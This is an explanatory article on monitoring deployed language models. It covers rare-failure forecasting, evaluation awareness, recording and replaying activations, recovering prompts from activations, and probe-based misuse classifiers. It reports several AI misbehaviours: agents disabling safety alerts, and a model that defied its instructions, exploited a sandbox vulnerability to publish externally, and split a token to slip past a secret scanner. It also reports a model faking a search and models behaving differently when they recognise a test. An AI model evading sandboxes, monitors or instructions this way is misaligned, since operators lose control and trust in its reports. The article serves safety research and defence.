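# Monitoring deployed large language models to catch safety incidents and to study how they work

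## What is post-deployment monitoring, and why are tests before release not enough?

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system while it is in real use. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, software, other models and sometimes people examine what the model reads, writes and does, and in some cases the numerical states inside it while it runs. Developers also test their models before release, but nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, as OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, conceded in December 2026. Tests therefore only approximate real use, and monitoring extends to situations they leave out.

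### How a deployed model works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one and from the lists belonging to earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surrounding software randomly draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and then a harmful one.

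Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering or between actions. Developers also connect models to tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies an action such as a web search or a computer command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. An agent is a model that works through a task in a loop of reasoning, tool calls and results. A typical agent session can include hundreds of tool calls, according to the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The transcript is the stored text of a session, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

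Deployment means putting a model into use for real work. External deployment serves the public or paying customers, while internal deployment serves the developer's own staff, who often have a model before anyone else and may give it broad access to the company's code and computers. The requests and outputs in either setting make up production traffic.

### What monitors look for

An incident is an event in which a deployed model caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside what it was authorised to do. Some incidents are misuse, in which a person asks for something harmful and the model provides it. Others are misalignment, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) describes as a model not doing what its builders want. In the internal case it reports, OpenAI's agents weakened and switched off alerts from a system meant to flag misbehaving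 models while working on two coding tasks. No outside party was harmed. A monitor can often detect misuse from the request, but to catch misalignment it has to look at what the model did next, because the request may be innocent.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one such system, the company's internal monitoring. Small classifiers first read activations, then a model reviews transcripts, agents investigate, and finally people respond.

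Organisations monitor deployed models to catch incidents while someone can still stop or limit them, and to understand how models behave and why. Both purposes draw on the same transcripts and activations. The March 2026 *New Report* from NIST, the United States standards agency, describes a practice that runs "from incident monitoring to field studies" and lists methods for detecting deceptive behaviour among the underexplored areas.

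### Failures too rare for a test set

Suppose a model fails badly in one session out of a million, and sessions are independent. If p is the probability of failure in each session, the chance that n tests show at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 tests, this is about 1%. A developer would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Over 100 million sessions after release, the expected number of failures is 100.

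Even a model that passes every test could fail many times after release. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

These magnitudes are realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The paper refines the arithmetic by giving each query its own probability pᵢ of eliciting the bad behaviour, estimated by sampling many answers to the query or by computing the probability of a particular harmful output. The chance of at least one failure across n queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few queries with unusually high probabilities tend to account for most of it.

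This makes it possible to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. The researchers convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to a deployment many times larger. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

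Such forecasts are useful, but deployed models still need monitoring. The line is based on only ten queries, and forecasts of the single riskiest query were too low 34% of the time. The largest deployments in the study had 90,000 queries, compared with billions a day in real use. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which is often false.

### Real tasks and test tasks

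Developers write many test prompts by hand, generate others artificially, and choose others because they caused failures before. These prompts are good for stress-testing, but they are a poor sample of what people ask for and can only cover problems that somebody thought of. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced a behavior that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking," which few test authors would have thought to look for. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had performed a search.

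To address this, the researchers in the same study build the test from real traffic. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. An automated audit of these replies would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The researchers also compared their method with a standard set of difficult prompts, on the categories of misbehaviour that both covered. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, their method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the standard prompts.

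The replay test also badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, predicting it in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses when the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mostly to differences between their replay setup and the live system, which engineers can presumably reduce. Other limits look harder to remove. Old conversations may not elicit a new model's new capabilities. An agent's behaviour also depends on live files, networks and services. A developer who gives an unreleased model access to these risks causing the harm the test was meant to predict, and one who simulates them has to get every detail right.

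A model's behaviour also changes after release. In the median case, misbehaviour rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison. Measurements taken on release day therefore become outdated. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes tracking these changes continuously by grouping similar requests, recording how the model's answers to them are distributed, and measuring how far that distribution moves from its starting point.

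### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Tests are easy to spot, largely because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a detector model labelled at least 98.9% of test sessions as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this awareness can skew test results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

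It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models said they were being tested but behaved much the same anyway. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation.

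Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, between how six OpenAI models handled warnings in a safety test and how they handled them in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it inferred, without being told, that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions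 planted in its material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, scores on this test partly depended on what the model thought was being tested. Models that scored higher also tended to do better in production, so the test kept some value for ranking them.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is not enough, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges that its models may notice evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company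 has the same concern about oversight in general. Monitoring real traffic doesn't require researchers to stage a test, but a model may still know that it is being monitored.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of failures that a developer's existing tests missed. The model was a general-purpose one designed to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The failures appeared when OpenAI gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use.

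In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the office messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's rules, under which entrants submit a pull request, a proposed change to the public code on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and opened the request. OpenAI closed the request quickly and the harm was slight, but the information could not be taken back because other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite the request.

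In another case, other systems had submitted successful solutions to a problem, but these were private. The model tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the whole string never reached the scanner. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

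OpenAI explains that its controls judged each action separately, while the problem was in the sequence of actions. Tests designed for shorter tasks can similarly miss behaviour that appears only after long effort, because a model that stops at the first obstacle never gets that far. Of the weaknesses of testing described above, the mismatch between test tasks and real ones best fits this episode. OpenAI does not suggest that the model had recognised the tests and behaved well because it was being tested.

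Because of incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions, which its models had done less well over long runs. It built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. It also gave users a better view of long sessions and more control over them.

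OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI describes everything they missed as low in severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines running under its owner's name and tried unsuccessfully to access some belonging to colleagues, for no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

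There is little evidence that the repair works. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it replayed, the detection rate or the number of false alarms, though it admits that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it is still reducing needless interruptions. A replayed model also may not repeat what it attempted the first time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. In his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing and for publishing, but objected that the safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the tendency to make them. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the real cause. He also asks why the earlier monitoring caught the incident only after it had happened, and how the new system will catch behaviour that nobody at OpenAI has anticipated.

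## What can be recorded from a running model, and what does it cost to keep?

A developer can record the text a deployed model reads and writes, the actions it takes on other computers, and the activations it computes. Text is small and easy to save, but activations are hundreds of thousands of times larger, and reading them interferes with the optimisations that make large models affordable to run.

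### Text, actions and internal states

The text consists of the session's transcript, including the chain of thought, plus the developer's standing instructions and any documents the model read. The software that runs tool calls can add facts the model never writes, such as the exact time or an error code.

The machines around the model record network and system logs. These logs list the servers a program contacted, the files it opened and the processes it started, and they don't depend on the model's own account of its work. When OpenAI's long-running model split an authentication token to get it past a scanner, it disguised the text of its program, but a network log could still have shown which server the program contacted.

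Operators also log data to help engineers keep the service running. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that these logs mostly cover things like request rates, delays and memory use. The logs don't capture the model's internal states.

A developer can record a model's internal states, or activations, by saving the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, or intermediate results inside a layer. These intermediate results include attention scores, which set how much weight earlier tokens get when the model processes each token. The developer can also compute something smaller from the activations while the model runs and save only that. For example, a small classifier called a probe can score activations for a property such as harmful intent, and a sparse autoencoder can represent them as a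 few active features from a large learned dictionary.

### Where a recorder attaches

Text passes through ordinary software on its way to and from the model, so a developer can copy it there. Activations exist only briefly, in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. A recorder therefore has to work inside the inference server, the program that runs the model for many users at once. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, gives no access to important internal states such as activations, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026).

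DMI-Lib, the recorder that Yu and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. An engineer adds a hook, which takes two lines of code, at the point in the model where the desired numbers appear.
2. When the computation reaches the hook, the GPU copies the numbers into a ring buffer, a reserved area of its memory that it fills and reuses in a circle, and continues with the model.
3. A separate process on the server's main processor collects the numbers in batches and matches them with the requests and tokens they came from.
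4. The same software writes the labelled numbers to a database.

Because the copying happens in the background, the model rarely has to wait for the recorder unless the buffer fills up.

### Why fast servers make this awkward

Servers get much of their speed from continuous batching, which combines tokens from many users' requests into one table at every step. The mix changes from step to step, so a recorder has to track which row belongs to which request. Research tools can avoid this problem by handling one request at a time. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a recorder for models split over several GPUs, but this approach would be far too slow for a public service.

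Servers also save time by capturing a sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it with fixed sizes and memory addresses. A hook written in ordinary Python interrupts this replay because the CPU has to run it each time. Most servers compute attention in small blocks and discard the scores without writing them to the GPU's main memory, so a recorder can't copy them.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) worked around the missing attention scores by saving only those above a threshold τ. Each token's scores sum to one, so at most 1/τ scores per token can exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, this is no more than 100 scores per token in each attention unit, however long the text is. The method reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for computing the scores a second time.

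For every token it processes, the server stores intermediate results in an attention cache for later tokens to use. This cache takes up a lot of GPU memory and limits how many requests can run at once, so any GPU memory a recorder uses reduces the server's capacity. When several requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions, the server can reuse the cache and skip the computation for those tokens, so a recorder gets no new activations for them.

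Large models are also too big for one GPU. Engineers may give each GPU some of the layers or divide every layer among several GPUs. If they divide the layers, the complete list of numbers may not be on any single GPU. DMI-Lib runs a separate recorder on each GPU and labels the pieces so that an analyst can join them later.

The connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer also limits how much data can be recorded. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 hooks in a stress test, the model produced data faster than the connection could carry it, and processing took roughly seven to eight times as long. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Discarding the data from some requests reduced the added processing time from 692% to 56%.

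Recording can change the model's output. A hook may force the GPU to round a value that it would otherwise have kept at higher precision. In a test on a small model, most hook positions left the output identical to the last bit, but two inside the attention calculation altered it slightly at 16-bit precision.

### What the open tools cost

Several open tools can now extract activations, but their effects on speed differ widely. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced NNsight, a Python library for inspecting and changing a model's internals, and NDIF, a service that lets researchers study large open-weight models remotely. vLLM Hook is a plug-in for vLLM that gives access to internal states. OrigaMI builds probes and similar tools into the operations that the server captures and replays.

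| Tool | Test | Measured cost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Seven hooks in every layer, offline | 0.4–6.8% overhead | Yu and colleagues |
| Standard PyTorch hooks | Same | 34.0–59.8% overhead | Yu and colleagues |
| NNsight | Same | 54.1–71.2% overhead | Yu and colleagues |
| vLLM Hook | All layers, live serving, one request a second | First token takes 10–15 times as long | Yu and colleagues |
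| OrigaMI | Nine probing and steering tools, one at a time | 1.8% lower throughput on average | Blum and colleagues |
| OrigaMI | Sparse autoencoder on one layer | 2.6–9.1% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| OrigaMI | Sparse autoencoders on five layers | 13.5–42.8% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |

Both teams tested their own systems against other people's, so their figures for rival tools deserve some caution. The vLLM Hook result, for instance, comes from copying every layer while the model waits. The project's *vLLM Hook* page reports much shorter delays, which don't grow with prompt length, when the tool saves only the last token's state. DMI-Lib's figures come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest deployed ones, and with the database held in memory. Moving the database to disk added about 3.5% to the running time of one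 test.

Another plug-in, vLLM-Lens, supports all four common ways of dividing work among GPUs and handles changing batches. Its developers measured it as 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on one GPU. The *vLLM-Lens* announcement also says that a planned version of NNsight closes this gap. The design trades flexibility for speed, since users have to edit the code to add new kinds of hooks.

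Reading activations for a probe adds little computation if the server is built for it. Google DeepMind already runs probes on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes the activations anyway, so only the probe itself adds computation. The paper's probes read a single layer near the middle of the model.

Sparse autoencoders need much more memory. When Blum and colleagues ran five of them on a 70-billion-parameter model, the autoencoders took 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. The server could handle about 35 requests at once with them running, and about 50 with them switched off and their memory returned to the attention cache.

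### The storage arithmetic

Consider a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers for every token. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B has this shape. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes:

- One layer: 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB per token.
- All layers: 16,384 × 80 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token.

A token of English text takes about 4 bytes. Its activations at one layer take about 4,000 times as much space, and its activations across all layers take more than 300,000 times as much. These figures assume that one list of numbers is saved per layer, and saving intermediate results as well would multiply them.

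The table below compares the options for a service that processes a billion tokens a day. The sparse-feature row assumes 50 active features per token and 6 bytes per feature to store its identity and strength.

| What the developer keeps | Storage per day |
|---|---|
| Activations from all layers | 1.3 PB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 TB |
| Activations from all layers, for 1% of sessions | 13 TB |
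| Sparse features from one layer | 0.3 TB |
| One 4-byte probe score per token | 4 GB |
| Text only | 4 GB |

A month of activations from all layers would take about 39 PB, while a month of text would fit on a laptop. Few developers would have reason to keep all those activations, so they have to decide which data they can do without.

A random sample is good for studying common behaviour but poor for investigating incidents. If 100 sessions go wrong in a day, a 1% sample will contain one of them on average. DMI-Lib instead lets operators give priority to requests whose content or identifier matches a pattern, but they have to know in advance which requests will matter.

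Probe scores cover all the traffic and take up almost no space, but each score measures only what its probe was trained to detect. A developer who later builds a better probe can't apply it to the saved scores. Analysts can search sparse features for things nobody was looking for when the features were recorded. But sparse features omit whatever the autoencoder's dictionary doesn't represent, and the server has to run the autoencoder on all the traffic to get them.

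### Replaying stored text

A developer can also keep only the text and recompute the activations later. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a single pass of the model over the whole transcript produces the activations for every position. The random sampling that chose the words doesn't have to be repeated, because the text is already fixed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this procedure, generating reasoning with vLLM and then running the finished text through the model again to collect activations.

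To replay a session accurately, the developer must keep the exact sequence of tokens, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. The record must include the standing instructions, chain of thought and tool results that the model read, as well as the visible conversation. The developer also needs the same version of the model in the same numerical format, and so must archive old versions after replacing them. Each replay takes GPU time, so replay suits selected sessions better than a whole day's traffic. It also happens after the session, so it can't stop an incident in progress.

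Recomputed activations may still differ slightly from the originals. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends on the order of addition, and a GPU may add in a different order when the batch size changes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes an analysis that identifies varying load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason LLM services give inconsistent answers. The problem is worst in BF16, a common 16-bit format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that BF16 stores numbers less precisely than FP16, another 16-bit format, so rounding is more likely to change which token scores highest.

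The choice of software library can also affect whether a rerun gives identical results. In an experiment in *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), rerunning the same computation in the same process gave bit-for-bit identical results at only 30% of positions. The cause was one attention library, and the reruns matched exactly when it was switched off.

These differences seem to matter little for probes as long as the text stays the same. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three small models and tested them under different batch sizes and numerical formats. Changing the batch size in BF16 shifted the activations by about 1%, but across all the changes only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts flipped. On generated text, the rate was 0.12–0.15% where the two runs had produced matching tokens and 12.9% where they had diverged. In BF16, changing the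 batch size caused a quarter of the runs to diverge by the twentieth token, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Investigators should therefore replay the stored tokens instead of regenerating the answer.

Khatri's evidence for replay is indirect, because the study compared live runs with one another. The probes also had simple tasks, detecting spam and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes for subtler properties might have more cases close to the threshold, where small numerical changes can change the classification.

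Replay is much less reliable for finding out what the model would have done next. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, stopped a 14-billion-parameter model partway through 200 problems and continued each one twice, once with the attention cache from the live run and once with a cache rebuilt from the same tokens in a single pass. In BF16, the two continuations differed on 166 of the 200 problems, and in 20 cases the difference changed whether the answer was correct. These changes mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy differed by only one percentage point. Repeating either method gave exactly the same result each time, so an investigator could easily assume that a replay with consistent results also matches the live run.

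Lorup traced the differences to the cache. When he swapped the two caches, every diverging continuation he tested followed the cache it received (24 of 24 cases, and 43 of 43 with a later version of the model). Rebuilding the cache one token at a time reproduced the live state exactly in all 12 cases tested, and with 32-bit numbers none of the 200 continuations differed. Both remedies are slower than an ordinary replay. The tests covered only one family of models, so the size of the effect in other families is unknown.

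Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones they use. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) reports that the choice of experts can differ between the software that runs a model and the software that trains it. Recording the choices during the original run and making the training software reuse them reduced the mismatch. A monitoring system could presumably do the same, since the identifiers of the chosen experts take up far less space than activations.

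### Recovering the user's text from activations

Activations can reveal exactly what a user wrote. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final internal state, under standard assumptions about how developers set up and train a model. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with matching states.

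Their recovery method, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first recorded state, then fixes that token and repeats the process for each later position. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. Recovering a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials, whereas testing every possible prompt of that length would take 50,000²⁰. SIPIT also uses the model's gradients to try likely tokens first.

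The method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an old model, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of two larger models, taking about two minutes per prompt for the one with 7 billion parameters and nine minutes for the one with 8 billion. The compression had added numerical noise, so slight inaccuracies in stored activations do not reliably prevent prompts from being recovered.

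Other researchers have used different methods to recover text from activations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer and concluded that these activations are as sensitive as the original text. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) examines services in which participants each run some of a model's layers. In a test on one dataset with a 65-billion-parameter model, a participant could recover 88.4% of the tokens from the activations it received.

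Most of these exact recoveries involved short prompts, and full transcripts would take much longer. An attacker also needs the model's weights to run SIPIT, but the developer's own staff may have them, and anyone can download an open-weight model's. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should carry the same data-protection obligations as the prompts they encode. This seems right, since a developer who deletes a conversation but keeps its activations may still be able to reconstruct it.

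The risk is smaller when the developer stores less. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the final token's state is enough in principle to identify a prompt, but they leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. A single probe score can't contain a whole message, but a score linked to an account can still expose something sensitive about the user.

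## How do probes on internal activations detect trouble in live traffic?

Probes add so little computation that a developer can use them to screen every request. Google and Anthropic have built misuse monitors based on these small classifiers, and OpenAI uses them as the first stage of its internal monitoring.

### Building a probe

A developer first collects example texts and labels each text 1 if it has the property the probe should detect and 0 if it doesn't. If all the harmful examples are about hacking and all the harmless ones are about cooking, a probe can tell them apart by subject alone. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened.

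The developer then runs every example through the model and collects the activations from one or more layers. It's hard to know in advance which layer represents the property most clearly, so the developer may train probes on several layers and keep the probe that does best on examples held back from training.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in a token's activations. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

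z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

The logistic function converts z, which can be any number, into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a layer produces only three numbers per token. If the numbers for one token are (0.5, −1, 2), the weights are (1, 0.5, 1.5) and b is −2, then z = 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1, and p is about 0.73. A real layer produces thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

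Training adjusts the probe's weights and b but doesn't change the model. It seeks to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for an example with label y is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. This loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. On a harmful example (y = 1), p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while p = 0.01 gives 4.6.

A session contains many tokens, so the probe has to combine their scores into one. The developer also has to choose a threshold above which the system flags a session. To flag 1% of harmless traffic, for instance, they can score 10,000 harmless sessions and set the threshold at the 100th highest score. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also flags more harmless ones. The threshold matters more than the exact value of p, which is often inaccurate as a probability because harmful texts are usually far more common in the training set than in real traffic.

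### How averaging hides a short passage

Pooling token scores by averaging them works on short texts but fails on long ones. Suppose every harmless token has a z of −1, every harmful token has a z of 5, and the system flags any text with a pooled score above 0. The table compares three ways of pooling, assuming the harmful tokens are next to each other.

| Text | Average | Highest token | Highest 10-token average |
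|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 2.00 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens, 20 of them harmful | −0.99 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 5 by mistake | −1.00 | 5 | −0.4 |

Averaging the token scores catches the harmful passage in the short text, but in the long one the passage barely changes the average. Taking the highest token score catches it at any length, but a single wrongly high score is enough to flag a harmless text. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a 40-token text has a 0.04% chance of a false alarm. The chance is about 10% for 10,000 tokens and almost 100% for 900,000. Averaging over short windows and taking the highest average avoids both problems in this example.

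Attention probes learn to give some tokens more weight than others. Dilution still affects them because the weights must sum to one. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens receive 95% of the total weight in the 40-token text, 4% in the 10,000-token text and 0.04% in a 900,000-token text.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes the user's input, and don't examine its answers. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

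The researchers trained most of their probes only on short inputs but also tested them on very long ones. They made the long inputs by surrounding real users' coding requests with publicly available code, which produced prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made long harmful prompts in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

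Their MultiMax design first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then has several scoring heads, each with its own learned weights. For each head it takes the highest score that any token in the text receives, and it adds these maxima together:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the processed activation of token j and vₕ is the list of weights for head h. A harmful passage contributes the same amount to this score however much other text surrounds it. The researchers used a related design for most of their further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then takes the highest one.

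They scored each classifier by a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed harmful requests, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight because nearly all real traffic is harmless and unrelated to security.

| Classifier | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmful short inputs missed | Weighted error |
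|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, switched to MultiMax pooling after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 21.93% |
| Ten-token windows (selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

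The results match the arithmetic above. Averaging missed almost every harmful long input, while taking only the maximum caught them all but flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory and had to be swapped in and out. The windowed design was nearly as accurate without any long training examples.

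Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 26% of conversations that began innocently and became harmful over several turns, twice the rate for Flash. Only 41 of the about 3,200 training examples were conversations of this kind. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work reliably in real use. No design they tried was best on every kind of input.

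The new probes are clearly cheaper than language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost according to the paper's opening figure. The figure also presents them as performing better, but the main results don't support this. Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower weighted errors than the selected probe, which beat only the smaller Flash-Lite. The weighted error also doesn't show how many harmful requests each classifier missed. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers gave missed requests a fifth of the weight when choosing the threshold. With that threshold, the windowed design flagged 0.2% of ordinary short traffic instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of harmful short requests instead of 9%.

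They also automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from a basic attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and roughly halved the test error. It also arrived at something very like MultiMax. Its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the hand-made probe's. Some of the apparent progress during the search was luck, since probes with the same design can perform quite differently depending on their random starting weights.

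Google has since put cyber-misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment, but they don't say which design Google chose or how often the probes make mistakes on live traffic.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade combines a cheap monitor with an expensive one. The cheap monitor examines everything and passes only some cases on, so the average cost of screening a request is

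c₁ + r × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and r is the share of requests passed on. If the cheap monitor is a probe, c₁ is close to zero and the cost depends almost entirely on r.

The cascade in the Gemini study uses two thresholds. The probe clears any request that scores below the lower one and flags any that scores above the upper one, and a prompted Gemini model decides the rest. To choose the thresholds, the researchers imagined sending every request to the larger model, then reassigned requests to the probe from both ends of the score ranking, always taking those that added the least error for each call saved. Some reassignments reduced the error because the probe was right where the larger model was wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the larger model alone.

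With Flash as the larger model, the cascade had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the cost saving.

The second, more compute-intensive monitor in a cascade can't catch harmful requests that the first doesn't forward. If the first forwards 95% of harmful requests and the second detects 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first monitor to forward far more requests than it would be acceptable to block.

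### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses a similar cascade for a different danger, requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of the model, whereas the Gemini probes read one. Reading fewer layers consistently gave worse results. The probe scores the request together with the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

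Scoring an unfinished answer makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The paragraph then appears in training once as harmful and once as harmless, and ordinary training pushes the probe's score for it towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each position in the text according to how harmful the probe already considers it:

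weight at position t = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of the same quantity over all positions)

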